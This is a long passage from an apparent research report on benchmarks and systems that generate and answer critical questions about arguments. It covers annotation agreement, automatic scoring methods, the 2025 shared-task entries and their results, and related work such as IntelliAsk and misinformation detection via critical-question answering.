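The main annotators were two misinformation specialists from Maldita.es, a Spanish fact-checking organisation. They had to decide whether each question could undermine the arguments in the intervention. On a trial batch of 250 questions, they agreed little more than chance would predict, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.19. Clearer definitions raised kappa only to 0.26 on a second batch. In the third round they had to give a reason whenever they rejected a question, and kappa rose to 0.54. This is moderate agreement, and they still disagreed on a fair number of questions.

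Calvo Figueras and Agerri published 186 of the interventions with their labels so that developers could work on them. They used the other 34 as the test set and kept its reference questions secret so that they wouldn't leak into the training data of future models. They chose test texts with a balanced mix of labels, so only 43% of the reference questions in the test set are useful, compared with 67% in the public part.

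### Scoring a new question

A model seldom writes a question that matches a reference question word for word, so the scoring program has to decide which one it most resembles. It works as follows:

1. A small language model converts the new question and every reference question for that text into vectors, which are lists of numbers. Questions with similar meanings should get vectors that point in similar directions.
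2. The program computes the cosine similarity between the new question's vector *N* and each reference vector *R*. This is 1 when the two point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles:

   cos(*R*, *N*) = (*R* · *N*) / (‖*R*‖ ‖*N*‖)

3. It finds the most similar reference question, *R*<sub>k</sub>, and applies a threshold:

   label(*N*) = label(*R*<sub>k</sub>) if cos(*R*<sub>k</sub>, *N*) > 0.65, and "not able to evaluate" otherwise.

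4. Each useful question earns a third of a point. The other labels earn nothing. A system's result is its average over all the texts, usually given as a percentage.

Calvo Figueras and Agerri compared several values for the threshold and chose a compromise between agreeing well with human judges and leaving few questions unmatched.

Suppose a system writes three questions about Fund B. The reference questions and similarities here are invented.

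| New question | Closest reference question | Similarity | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which analysts recommend Fund B? | Who are the "leading analysts"? (useful) | 0.82 | Useful |
| How many clients does the firm have? | What is the total number of clients? (unhelpful) | 0.74 | Unhelpful |
| Does the firm earn a fee when I buy Fund B? | Do the analysts have a good record? (useful) | 0.41 | No match |

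The first question earns a third of a point and the second earns nothing. The score for the third, about the fee, depends on who runs the test. In the 2025 contest, human judges reviewed the unmatched questions in each team's best entry (Calvo Figueras, Bengoetxea and colleagues, 2025, *Overview of the Critical Questions Generation Shared Task*). A judge who accepted the fee question would bring the total to 2/3, and a judge who enforced the rule on new concepts would leave it at 1/3. On the *Critical Questions Generation Leaderboard*, a public ranking run by HiTZ, the research centre behind the benchmark, a program counts every unmatched question as invalid without human review, so the total is 1/3.

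Automatic scoring can therefore lower a system's score for asking a good question that nobody had thought of. According to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, 28% of the questions from the contest's winning entry had no match, and human review raised the entry's score from 50.0 to 67.6. The judges must have found roughly six in ten of the unmatched questions useful. A simple baseline that Calvo Figueras and colleagues ran on a smaller model gained less than one point from the same review. If better systems ask more original questions, automatic scores will understate their lead.

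Adding more reference questions reduces the problem. After the contest, Calvo Figueras and Agerri added its human-checked questions to the test set, bringing the total to about 69 per text. The leaderboard uses a set of similar size. In an earlier version of their benchmark paper, they estimate that about 35% of two baseline models' questions had gone unmatched under cosine scoring, and that with the larger set the automatic methods missed only 5% of the useful ones.

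### A language model as the matcher

Cosine similarity is a crude test of whether two questions ask for the same thing. The alternative is to give a language model the new question and all the reference questions, and have it pick the one that asks for the same information or report that none does. If there is a match, the new question takes the reference question's label, as before. Calvo Figueras and Agerri tried this with Claude 3.5 Sonnet and with Gemma 3 12B, a smaller model with downloadable weights.

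The table compares the three matchers. The first three numeric columns show kappas, and the last shows the Pearson correlation with the contest's human-checked results, where 1 would be a perfect linear match.

| Matcher | Agreement with a human matcher | Agreement with final human labels | Same, with the larger reference set | Correlation with contest results |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosine similarity | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.48 | 0.69 |
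| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.57 | 0.28 | About 0.40 | 0.86 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.44 | 0.31 | About 0.40 | 0.80 |

Two people who did this evaluation by hand agreed with a kappa of about 0.59, so no automatic method could be expected to score much higher. By that standard, Claude matches questions about as well as a person does. The drop from the first column to the second comes from unmatched questions, which people could label but the programs could not.

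With the larger reference set, cosine similarity agrees best with people about individual questions but is the worst at comparing systems. Calvo Figueras and Agerri do not explain this. Perhaps the language models' mistakes fall fairly evenly on all systems and largely cancel out, while cosine similarity gives higher scores to systems whose wording resembles the references. A developer who wants to know which of two systems is better should probably use Claude as the matcher, and one who needs a free and repeatable check can use cosine similarity.

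Without the reference questions, models were poor at applying the three labels themselves. No model's agreement with the human labels exceeded a kappa of 0.1, and rewording the prompt, adding examples and fine-tuning barely helped. One of them, Prometheus 2, was built to evaluate other models' output, but it often adopted the mistakes in the questions it was judging. In one text, Donald Trump calls the mainstream media the best person in Clinton's campaign, meaning that the media are on her side. A model misread this and asked how that person had been influenced by the media. Prometheus 2 accepted the misreading and labelled the question useful.

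These judges date from 2024 and early 2025, and newer models may do better. But the difficulty seems to extend beyond this benchmark. *ArgBench* (2026), which combines 46 argument tasks, found that assessing argument quality was the hardest skill for the five families of language model it tested.

### Results for eleven models

Calvo Figueras and Agerri gave eleven models the same prompt, which listed the kinds of question to avoid, and ran each model three times. The figures are the percentage of useful questions according to each matcher, with unmatched questions counted as not useful.

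| Model | Cosine | Claude | Gemma | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 56.2 | 50.3 | 62.4 | 56.3 |
| GPT-4o | 52.3 | 52.9 | 58.2 | 54.5 |
| o4-mini | 53.3 | 50.3 | 58.8 | 54.1 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 53.3 | 51.6 | 57.2 | 54.0 |
| Llama 3 70B | 53.9 | 48.5 | 58.2 | 53.5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 57.7 | 47.2 | 53.3 | 52.7 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 52.9 | 47.7 | 55.6 | 52.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 70B | 47.8 | 48.7 | 57.3 | 51.3 |
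| Llama 3 8B | 50.2 | 42.3 | 55.1 | 49.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1 Llama 8B | 44.9 | 36.2 | 50.7 | 43.9 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 43.3 | 43.9 | 43.0 | 43.4 |

The best of these models wrote a useful question a little more than half the time. A program that picked three of the original reference questions at random would score about 43, level with the two weakest models.

The order near the top means little, because eight models lie within about five points of each other and some models' scores varied by that much between runs. With 34 texts and three questions each, a single question changes a score by about one point. A different model also comes first under each matcher. Claude showed no sign of favouring its own questions, since it ranked GPT-4o highest. A more reliable result is that, within each family, the larger version beat the smaller one, usually by a modest margin. All eleven models are now old,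 so these scores don't set a limit on what current models can do.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet got the top score while relying heavily on one formula, "What evidence supports the claim that…", which it completed with a claim from the text. Half of the Qwen models' questions followed one of two such templates. The larger Qwen model and Claude still scored well because they were better at choosing which claim to insert. Naming a claim makes the question specific, so the formula easily gets around the ban on generic questions. On a standard measure of variety, where 0 would mean identical texts, Claude scored 0.17 and o4-mini 0.33.

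The program labels each question separately, so three versions of the same useful question would earn full marks. Such repetition is a practical risk because, at their most predictable setting, the Gemma 2 models wrote one question three times, and Calvo Figueras and Agerri had to change the setting.

### Useful in whose judgement?

All these figures are ultimately based on people's judgments of whether a question could undermine an argument. Nobody tested whether readers who saw the questions reasoned better, changed their minds or noticed a trick. Calvo Figueras and Agerri leave that test to future work.

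There is a decent case for accepting the substitute. A question whose answer could not affect an argument is unlikely to help anyone test it, so removing such questions is worthwhile whatever readers do with the rest. Fact-checkers, whose job is to question dubious claims, set the standard. Testing with readers would also mean recruiting people for every new system, whereas the leaderboard returns a score within minutes. Some older evidence also links critical questions to the quality of reasoning. Song and colleagues (2014), cited in the 2024 study, found that noting which critical questions came up in students' essays helped to predict the grades.

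One objection to the usefulness labels is that usefulness depends on the reader. A fact-checker may see no point in a question about a term's meaning that a first-time investor needs answered, and the investor may find a question the fact-checker admires too hard to answer. The labels also ignore how much a question matters. The guidelines, as given to the language-model judges, forbid calling a question unhelpful merely because a better one exists. This rule keeps the labels consistent, but it gives a question about a minor premise the same credit as one that exposes the main flaw. For example, Fund B's critic could get a perfect score by asking three useful questions about the analysts' track record and none about the fee.

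A more serious objection is that the score does not measure whether questions make readers distrust sound arguments. Systems must write three questions about every text, and the benchmark does not record which arguments are sound. A question earns a third of a point if its answer *could* challenge the argument, even when the true answer would support it. That is reasonable for a tool that helps people think, but a safeguard against manipulation has to make people harder to fool without reducing their trust in sound arguments by a similar amount. A system could top the ranking while making readers suspicious of everything, including honest advice.

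The benchmark is therefore good enough to tell a weak question-writer from a decent one and to show which design choices help. It cannot support a claim that a system protects anyone, partly because its texts are English-language debates and online comments, and none is a sales message from a chatbot.

In *CRITICS*, Agerri, Aldabe and colleagues (2026) describe a three-year project to generate critical questions as feedback on students' science answers in Basque, French, German and Lithuanian. They call automatic evaluation of such questions an open problem and say human evaluation is still essential. They plan to have science teachers and researchers assess the output, so usefulness would again be measured by expert judgment.

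## Systems that generate critical questions: the 2025 shared task and later work

The benchmark's first large trial was a shared task, a contest in which every team runs its system on the same unseen data. Calvo Figueras and colleagues launched it in February 2025. Nineteen teams registered and thirteen submitted results. Teams had six weeks to develop their systems on the 186 public interventions, then generated three questions for each of the 34 test interventions, 102 in all. Each team could submit up to three versions, called runs. After automatic scoring, three organisers labelled the unmatched questions in each team's best run by hand.

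### Scores and their margin of error

The table lists every team's best run. The organisers also entered two baselines, each a single model with a plain prompt.

| Team | Main model | Useful questions before hand review | After hand review | Final score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | GPT-4o | 51 | 69 | 67.6 |
| COGNAC | GPT-4o-mini | 63 | 64 | 62.7 |
| StateCloud | Qwen2.5 72B, QwQ 32B and DeepSeek-R1 | 48 | 61 | 59.8 |
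| DayDreamer | GPT-4o-mini | 57 | 60 | 58.8 |
| Webis | Gemma 2 9B and Phi-4 14B | 53 | 58 | 56.9 |
| TriLLaMa | Llama 3.1 405B | 55 | 57 | 55.9 |
| Mind_Matrix | DeepHermes 3 8B | 43 | 57 | 55.9 |
| CriticalBrew | Mistral 24B | 53 | 56 | 54.9 |
| Lilo&stitch | No description | 50 | 55 | 53.9 |
| Baseline | Gemma 2 9B | 53 | 54 | 52.9 |
| Tdnguyen | GPT-4o | 50 | 53 | 52.0 |
| ARG2ST | Llama 3 70B | 46 | 51 | 50.0 |
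| CUET_SR34 | Llama 3 8B, fine-tuned | 44 | 49 | 48.0 |
| Baseline | Qwen2.5-VL 72B | 42 | 45 | 44.1 |
| Nompt | Not stated | 30 | 39 | 38.2 |

With 102 questions per entry, the winner's 67.6 means 69 useful questions, five more than COGNAC. The organisers give no margin of error. A back-of-the-envelope one, which is not theirs, treats the questions as independent draws:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n) = √(0.676 × 0.324 / 102) ≈ 0.046, or 4.6 points

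The standard error of the difference between two such scores is larger, at about 6.7 points, so the winner's lead of 4.9 could easily be due to chance. This calculation is rough. Three questions about one hard text tend to fail together, so each score is less certain than this estimate suggests. But all the teams worked from the same texts, which makes comparisons between them somewhat more reliable.

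There is also direct evidence of noise. Zhou, Saadat-Yazdi and Kökciyan (2025), in *DayDreamer at CQs-Gen 2025*, submitted the same GPT-4o-mini system twice to test its stability. Before hand review, one run had 57 useful questions and the other 51, a bigger gap than the one between first and second place.

The winner's lead of 15 questions over the better baseline is harder to attribute to chance. Most of the teams in between can't be reliably ranked. Four of the thirteen teams did worse than a plain prompt to Gemma 2 9B, a model small enough to run on a good laptop.

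### How hand review changed the winner

COGNAC ranked first and ELLIS Alicante sixth among the teams under automatic scoring. Manual review then added 18 useful questions to ELLIS Alicante's total and one to COGNAC's.

Unmatched questions are often poor. Reviewers accepted only three of DayDreamer's 19. Ramponi, Genoni and Tonelli (2025), in *ARG2ST at CQs-Gen 2025*, also report 19, of which five were useful and 13 invalid. An unmatched question may be a good one that nobody had thought of or one not worth asking, and the similarity score doesn't distinguish between the two.

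According to *ELLIS Alicante at CQs-Gen 2025*, the winning team tried to reduce unhelpful and invalid questions during development and accepted that many others would go unmatched, checking some of those by hand. As a result, its best score on the public data, 64.4, was the second lowest among the ten teams that gave the organisers scores on that data. Webis had the highest, 84.0, but finished fifth.

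Every team's scores on the public data were inflated. Ramponi and colleagues note that the scoring script teams used during development accepted a match at a similarity of 0.60, whereas the test required 0.65. The test texts also had a smaller share of useful reference questions. In addition, many teams tuned their prompts or trained classifiers on the same public questions they used to measure progress.

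First place is still not quite settled, because the organisers reviewed only one run per team by hand. They later rescored every run against the larger set of reference questions. The winning run came first, clearly or narrowly, under two of the three matching methods, but COGNAC's second run tied with it at 66.7 when Gemma was the matcher. Nobody had reviewed the unmatched questions from COGNAC's run by hand, so it may deserve a higher score.

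### The winning method

ELLIS Alicante's system splits the work between a model that writes questions, the Questioner, and one that selects them, the Judge:

1. The Questioner receives the intervention, definitions of a critical question and a scheme, and the schemes present in the text with their question templates.
2. It writes eight candidates in one go, four of them guided by the schemes and four not. Asking for all the questions at once reduces repetition.
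3. The Judge receives the same background and an instruction to be strict and sceptical. It selects the three questions that a reader should raise before accepting the arguments.
4. If several candidates overlap, the Judge treats the repetition as a sign of importance and keeps the best version.

For the Fund B message, the expert-opinion template might produce "Are the analysts who recommend Fund B reliable?" A free question might be "Why would someone who waits a month miss the whole year's gains?" The templates for the message's schemes probably wouldn't produce that question. If two more candidates were also about the analysts, the Judge should keep only one of the three, leaving room for the question about timing.

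The paper's abstract describes a system of two small open-source models and goes on to say that the system came first. The body shows that a different version won. The team submitted three runs with the same design:

| Questioner | Judge | Automatic score | After hand review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B | 36.3 | Not reviewed |
| Llama 3.1 8B | GPT-4o | 44.1 | Not reviewed |
| GPT-4o | GPT-4o | 50.0 | 67.6 |

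The run that used only small open models, which a school could operate privately on its own computers, therefore did not win. Its quality is hard to judge because its score with the larger set of reference questions was between 48 and 62, depending on the matcher.

GPT-4o alone does not explain the win either, since Tdnguyen prompted the same model to reason step by step and scored just below the Gemma baseline. Calvo Figueras and colleagues conclude that the choice of model mattered more than the wording of the prompt, and several teams report the same. But the contest wasn't a controlled experiment, and entries that shared a model differed in almost everything else.

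### Other ways to write the candidates

DayDreamer follows Walton's theory most closely. Once its model has filled in a scheme's template, it receives that scheme's critical questions in the same conversation and adapts them to the completed argument. If this yields too few questions, the model writes three more without a template. DayDreamer then ranks the candidates in a new conversation that contains only them and the intervention, and keeps the top three.

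Zhou and colleagues built the system up in stages, and the percentages below come from automatic scoring on the public data.

| Version | Useful | Unhelpful | Invalid | Unmatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt, no pipeline | 72.0 | 13.8 | 3.9 | 10.2 |
| Pipeline, each stage prompted separately | 56.8 | 12.2 | 1.8 | 29.2 |
| Pipeline as one conversation | 62.9 | 13.1 | 1.3 | 22.8 |
| Plus grouping repeated schemes together | 65.4 | 13.3 | 3.8 | 17.6 |
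| Plus a better ranking prompt | 68.3 | 12.0 | 3.9 | 15.8 |
| Minus four ill-defined templates | 72.2 | 8.8 | 2.9 | 16.1 |

The pipeline produced about as many useful questions as the plain prompt. Zhou and colleagues mainly wanted to reduce bad questions, and unhelpful questions did fall by five points. But unmatched questions rose by six points, and on the test set the reviewers rejected 16 of DayDreamer's 19 unmatched questions. Some of the apparent improvement may therefore come from bad questions that the scoring program left unmatched instead of labelling unhelpful.

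The last row is the most instructive. Four of the dataset's scheme labels, such as "ERPracticalReasoning", do not appear in Walton's catalogue. For each of these, the team had used the closest ordinary template, and these cases produced most of the invalid questions. When the team removed the templates and had the model work from the text alone, the share of useful questions rose by four points. A wrong template was worse than none, as with the mislabelled Fund B sentence earlier.

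COGNAC relied on examples instead of theory. In *COGNAC at CQs-Gen 2025*, Islam, Erana and Finlayson (2025) first had GPT-4o study the labelled public questions and describe how the useful ones differed from the rest. They used its findings to write a new prompt for the cheaper GPT-4o-mini, which raised the share of useful questions on public data from 62% to 76%. Not all the findings were sound, since GPT-4o treated the form "If… then…?" as a sign that a question was invalid, although useful questions take that form too.

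For each new text, the system then finds the two most similar public interventions by comparing vectors. It adds both to the prompt as examples, each with three useful questions, one unhelpful question and one invalid question. With these examples, 83% of the generated questions were useful, compared with 78% when the two examples were chosen at random.

The same entry scored 62.7 on the test. Islam and colleagues acknowledge that relying on the public set for examples may limit how well the system handles new kinds of argument. For example, the set would have no close match for a sales message about an investment fund, so the two texts the system retrieved might have little in common with the message.

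StateCloud, in third place, had the best result without a proprietary model. It pooled questions from three large open models. Two of them, QwQ and DeepSeek-R1, write out their reasoning before they answer. These two were no better than ordinary models under automatic scoring, but far more of their questions went unmatched. StateCloud gained 13 useful questions from hand review, which suggests that automatic scoring underrated it.

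### Choosing three questions from many

The rules required exactly three questions. Most of the stronger teams generated more and kept three, and every team that did so reported an improvement. Their tests suggest that choosing which questions to keep is the weakest part of the systems.

The ELLIS Alicante team measured this with its small models. Three questions chosen at random from the same eight candidates were useful 55.9% of the time, and the Judge's three were useful 59.3% of the time. An oracle that could look up the labels reached 93.5%, so the candidates for nearly every text included close to three useful questions, but the Judge often missed them. The labels were automatic, the texts came from the easier public data, and GPT-4o may be a better judge than Gemma 2 9B, but the gap between the Judge and the oracle is very wide.

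Language models seem to be too generous as selectors. Turkstra, Nabhani and Al-Khatib (2025), in *TriLLaMA at CQs-Gen 2025*, had Llama 3.1 405B write ten questions per text and then tried three ways of choosing among them:

- **Plain classification:** Llama 3.1 70B labels each question in response to a simple prompt. This scored 53.9 automatically.
- **Debate:** two models argue over which questions are useful, with a rebuttal round, and a third model declares a winner, whose list becomes the output. This scored 52.0.
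- **Deliberation:** three models discuss the list for up to three rounds and vote. This scored 37.3.

The classifiers labelled 75–85% of the questions useful, but only 44% of those with official labels were useful. Turkstra and colleagues think the models were checking whether a question was relevant to the text, which is easier than checking whether it would weaken the argument. Discussion did not help. The models lost track of where they were in the debate, ignored their opponents' replies and tried to discuss all ten questions at once. Discussing one question at a time might work better, but the team did not test that. Deliberation scored low partly because nobody reviewed its 26 unmatched questions, but it was still far behind when the organisers rescored it with the larger reference set.

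CriticalBrew also had several models confer, and gave them personalities. Its best version combined two easy-going agents with an overconfident one. The number of agents and how they took turns in debate or discussion affected the results, but the personalities did not.

Other teams trained a small classifier to select the questions. *Webis at CQs-Gen 2025* (Kanadan, Kiesel and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which Gemma 2 and Phi-4 write three questions each. ModernBERT, a compact model for classifying text, estimates how likely each question is to be useful, and the system keeps the top three. The team trained the classifier on the human-labelled questions and about 67,800 generated ones, which they labelled with the official scoring script. On public data, the system scored 84, compared with 72 for Gemma alone. On the test, the automatic scores were 49.0 for Gemma alone, 52.0 with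 the classifier, and 48.0 with a version of the classifier trained only on the human labels.

The gain on public data was misleading because the classifier had trained on the reference questions for those texts. Its training labels also came from the similarity script, so to some extent it learned to pick questions that the scoring program rates highly. In the later, more favorable rescoring, both versions of the classifier scored higher than Gemma alone. Selecting questions with a trained classifier therefore probably helps a little, but by much less than 12 points.

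### Did argumentation schemes help?

Calvo Figueras and colleagues report that three of the top four teams found schemes helpful, and conclude that schemes lead to more useful questions. The teams' own comparisons give weaker support for this conclusion. All figures in the table are percentages of useful questions under automatic scoring on public texts.

| System | Without schemes | With schemes |
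|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante, small models, all schemes in one prompt | 57.7 | 56.5 |
| Same, one prompt per scheme | 57.7 | 51.6 |
| Same, candidates with and without schemes combined | 57.7 | 62.4 |
| DayDreamer, full pipeline against a plain prompt | 72.0 | 72.2 |
| COGNAC, examples retrieved by text | 83 | 81 |
| COGNAC, examples retrieved by text and questions | 79 | 82 |
| Webis, Gemma 2 | 72 | 72 |

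Only two of the top four entries, the winner's and DayDreamer's, used schemes. Neither COGNAC's nor StateCloud's best entry used them. Of the prompts ARG2ST tried, those with scheme names added gave the worst results. Ramponi and colleagues suspect that the names helped little because nothing showed which part of the text each one referred to.

The best evidence that schemes help, though shaky, is that the winner's mixed setup scored almost five points higher than its setup without schemes. The mixed setup averaged 57.2 over three runs on the whole public set, but the team did not run the scheme-free setup on that set for comparison. In the mixed setup, 81% of the questions that the Judge kept came from the prompt with schemes. That is weak evidence for schemes, because the Judge's own prompt also contained them and the Questioner's scheme-based questions were no more useful on average than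 its others.

These systems could also use the dataset's list of the schemes in each intervention, which trained people had identified. For a new text, a model would have to identify the schemes itself, and DayDreamer's experience with ill-defined templates suggests that wrong labels could cancel any benefit.

### Usefulness against variety

Several teams noticed that schemes made questions more alike. Kanadan and colleagues found them rigid and formulaic, and the ELLIS Alicante team used schemes for only half of its candidate questions for this reason. Calvo Figueras and colleagues checked this with a measure based on file compression. Repetitive text compresses well, so a set of questions that compresses poorly scores high for variety.

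| Team | Final score | Variety, all questions | Variety, useful questions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| ELLIS Alicante | 67.6 | 0.373 | 0.405 |
| COGNAC | 62.7 | 0.287 | 0.306 |
| StateCloud | 59.8 | 0.350 | 0.388 |
| DayDreamer | 58.8 | 0.320 | 0.364 |
| ARG2ST | 50.0 | 0.383 | 0.429 |
| Nompt | 38.2 | 0.388 | 0.459 |

COGNAC and DayDreamer, which placed second and fourth in the contest, generated the least varied questions of the thirteen teams. Nompt generated the most varied questions and placed last. The organisers see a trade-off between variety and performance, which the winner eased by mixing the two kinds of prompt.

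Schemes may explain only part of this pattern. The variety figures average each team's three runs, and one of COGNAC's runs used no schemes. All three of COGNAC's runs used a prompt that described the typical wording of useful questions and gave sample questions to imitate. Either the description or the samples could make the output uniform. Nobody measured the variety of one system's questions with and without schemes.

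The compression score also measures wording more than substance. A tool that asked "Does anyone pay this source?" about every text that cites an expert would score badly for variety, even though the question would be good each time. In the 2024 study, Walton's templates led to more questions about sources and exceptions. Schemes might therefore make questions sound more alike while covering more kinds of weakness, and the score would reflect only the similarity.

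Ramponi and colleagues sorted ARG2ST's 102 questions by type. Twenty-four asked for evidence, and 15 of those were useful. Seven asked for details of a policy, and one of those was useful. Only one question, which was not useful, concerned anybody's credibility, so a system like this would be unlikely to generate a question about who gains from the sale of Fund B.

### Typical errors

The organisers examined the six lowest-scoring interventions across all entries. Three kinds of mistake stand out, and each would also matter outside the contest.

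Some questions took the speaker's side. In one text, Lester Holt, who moderated one of the 2016 presidential debates, questions Donald Trump and accuses him of having lied for years. The systems were supposed to question Holt's argument, but many of them wrote more questions for Trump. The equivalent for Fund B would be "Can you afford to miss this year's gains?", which supports the seller's pitch. A tool that made this mistake while a user was reading a manipulative message would strengthen the message.

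Systems also invented missing context. The very short Clinton text mentioned earlier does not name the agreement she opposed (NAFTA, the North American trade deal), so many systems made something up. Kanadan and colleagues found that short texts often led to generic or unhelpful questions because the models had little to work with. The Fund B message is only three sentences long, so it may also be a hard case.

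The third mistake was misidentifying who was arguing for what. One speaker on *The Moral Maze* defends laws that protect people with housing loans over their lenders, and the systems often got the speaker's stance wrong. Some airline comments came with the message they replied to, and systems generated questions about the wrong one. The organisers attribute part of that problem to the dataset's format. *Moral Maze* texts were hard in general, perhaps because their subjects are technical.

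Nompt designed its system to avoid the first mistake and to keep new concepts out of the questions. The system hides the speaker's name, extracts the main points and generates questions only from those. None of its questions about Holt's texts favored him, but it still came last, with 39 useful questions. Reducing a text to its main points may remove details that a good question needs.

### Training a model to ask better questions

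Nearly all the contest entries changed only the question-writing model's instructions. The few attempts at fine-tuning went badly. ELLIS Alicante's fine-tuned models often didn't follow their instructions, and CUET_SR34's fine-tuned Llama scored below the Gemma baseline. The ELLIS Alicante team attributed this failure of its models to the difficulty of the task and the small amount of training data.

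A related task offers a test with more data. Sharma, Vats and colleagues (2026), in *IntelliAsk*, trained models to write the kind of question that a peer reviewer asks about a scientific paper. They proceeded as follows:

1. They collected about 151,000 questions from public reviews at a machine-learning conference, and filtered out trivial, repetitive and vague ones until 15,500 remained.
2. Experts who did not know where the questions came from rated 572 pairs of a question and a paper. Each question got 0 or 1 for effort (does answering it take thought?), evidence (does it point to specific content?) and grounding (is it about this paper, or would it fit almost any?).
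3. They trained a reward model, a program that predicts these ratings. Its predictions were right 72% of the time on pairs it had not seen, compared with 53% for GPT-5 without special training.
4. They used it for reinforcement learning. The question-writing model produces several questions about a paper, the reward model scores each one, and training makes high-scoring questions more likely.

They also tried supervised fine-tuning, in which a model simply learns to reproduce the reviewers' questions. The scores below are out of 3.

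| Source of questions | Scored by the reward model | Scored by people |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B, untrained | 0.02 | – |
| Same, supervised fine-tuning | 0.03 | – |
| Same, reinforcement learning | 0.17 | – |
| Qwen3 32B, untrained | 0.28 | – |
| Same, reinforcement learning (IntelliAsk-32B) | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.51 | 0.60 |
| o3 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Human reviewers | – | 1.57 |

Supervised fine-tuning taught the 7B model to sound like a reviewer but barely improved its questions. A model trained to imitate good questions seems to learn their style before it learns what makes them good. Supervised fine-tuning failed here even with more than 13,000 training questions, so a shortage of data may not fully explain the failures in the contest. Reinforcement learning worked better, but the small model's questions were still poor.

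A weakness of the comparison between the two kinds of training is that the reward model did the scoring. Reinforcement learning had optimised the questions for that same model, so some of the gain could come from fitting its scoring rather than from better questions. Human ratings give some reassurance, since people rated IntelliAsk-32B slightly above Gemini 2.5 Pro, though below o3, on more than 100 papers. But they did not rate untrained Qwen3 32B, so there is no human measure of how much the training improved it. Human reviewers' own questions scored more than twice as high as IntelliAsk's.

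The same method could be applied to critical questions about everyday arguments, but its success would depend on the reward. The contest's classifiers would provide a poor reward because they called most questions useful. A reward model trained on the benchmark's labels could do better, but it would carry over the rule against new concepts. Sharma and colleagues also mention the risk that reviewers might use the model's most complicated questions as an excuse to reject a paper. A sound argument could likewise be rejected because nobody has time to answer a hard question about it.

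### From debates to classrooms and news

The models used in the contest date from 2024 and early 2025, and current ones are much more capable. HiTZ maintains a public leaderboard for the task that is open to newer systems. Other groups have since applied the task to new material.

The contest used only English data, and its top teams relied on proprietary models. CRITICS, the European science-education project introduced earlier, responds to both limitations. Agerri and colleagues plan a system with three linked parts. The first translates scientific papers, giving priority to open models. The second turns the translations into teaching material. The third assesses students' answers, looks for misconceptions and fallacies, and responds with critical questions, feedback and grades. The team will build and test it on 500 assessments from higher education, each with students' responses and a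 teacher's verdict. The paper has no results yet.

In CRITICS the questions go to the person who made the argument, whereas in the shared task they were meant for a reader examining someone else's. A student asked "What evidence supports this step?" can look for some. The questions must also fit the lesson's learning goals, so a question that meets the benchmark's definition of useful could still be wrong for the class.

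A 2025 track at TREC, a long-running series of contests in information retrieval, asked for systems that help people judge whether an online news article is trustworthy. Its first task is to generate critical questions about the article. *From Questions to Trust Reports* (Alwasiak, Nnolim and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to write the questions. The system then filters them by meaning and groups similar ones to keep the final set varied, without relying on a judge model to notice repetition.

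The track's second task is to write a report on the article's trustworthiness using evidence from a large collection of web pages, whereas the shared task asked only for questions. A reader of the Fund B message who asks whether anyone pays the analysts needs an answer from a source other than the chatbot, and a system that searches for evidence might find one.

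## Having a model answer critical questions about an argument

A critical question tests an argument only if somebody answers it, and answering takes more knowledge than asking. A model can ask whether anyone pays the analysts behind Fund B without knowing, but if it answers "no", it makes a factual claim that may be false. Calvo Figueras and Agerri chose question-writing as their task partly to avoid this problem.

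It also matters whose argument the model examines. The model may answer questions about someone else's message, a plan it has just drafted, or a verdict it has given and must now defend.

### Somebody else's argument

Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence (2025), in *An Explainable Framework for Misinformation Identification via Critical Question Answering*, proposed detecting misinformation by having a model answer critical questions about an argument. One program identifies the argument's scheme, which determines the list of critical questions. A second program answers each question yes or no. If an answer counts against the argument, the argument is marked as potential misinformation, and that question serves as the explanation.

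In their example, a writer argues that gun owners should need a background check and training, much as drivers need a licence. This is an argument from analogy, and its first critical question is whether differences between the two cases undermine the comparison. The answer is yes, so the argument counts as potential misinformation. That is a harsh verdict on an ordinary policy argument, since a critic could point to some difference between almost any two cases.

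To train and test the programs, an OpenAI model wrote 4,000 arguments covering 20 argument schemes, and experts kept 3,566. For 1,794 of these, annotators answered 4,687 critical questions and noted the evidence for their answers. Their agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.42. The table gives macro F1 out of 100 on the 462 test questions.

| Model | Argument only | With the annotators' evidence |
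|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa, fine-tuned | 70.7 | 73.9 |
| GPT-4, prompted | 63.5 | 62.5 |
| Mixtral 8x7B, prompted | 28.7 | 34.6 |

GPT-4 answered yes to 53.3% of the questions whose correct answer was no, a result Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence consider far from usable. A model that makes this error so often would probably confirm that Fund B's analysts are reliable. Newer models may make it less often, but the extra evidence in the last column would still be a problem, because it came from the people who wrote the correct answers. A working system would have to find its own evidence.

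The first program is also a weak point. RoBERTa again labelled model-written arguments almost perfectly but did poorly on real debate, where its best score was 44.8 with eight families of schemes. Ruiz-Dolz and Lawrence tested the two programs separately, so they did not measure how often the whole system catches misinformation.

### A model's own plan

In *Critical-Questions-of-Thought*, Castagna, Sassoon and Parsons (2024) had models question their own reasoning before answering. The questions come from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who divided an argument into six parts. In the Fund B message, the claim is that the user should buy, and the data is that leading analysts recommend the fund. The warrant, which links the two, is that what leading analysts recommend is right for this user. Backing supports the warrant, a qualifier such as "probably" limits the claim, and a rebuttal names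 exceptions.

The procedure has four steps:

1. The model drafts a plan for solving the problem, divided into premises and conclusions, without giving a final answer.
2. It answers eight yes-or-no questions about the plan. Are the premises clearly defined? Do evidence or accepted facts support them? Does the reasoning connect premises to conclusions logically? Are those connections valid? Does it avoid fallacies? Does the conclusion follow? Does the reasoning fit established knowledge? Is the conclusion plausible?
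3. With at least seven positive answers, the model moves on. Otherwise it starts again with a new plan. After five rounds the pass mark drops to five, and after ten the model goes ahead with its latest plan regardless.
4. The model follows the plan and writes its answer.

All eight questions would fit any text, so they give the model no hint of where a flaw might be.

Castagna and colleagues tried the procedure on 20 reasoning and 20 maths problems from MT-Bench, a standard test of chatbots. They compared it with a plain prompt and with an instruction to think step by step. GPT-4o scored the answers from 1 to 10.

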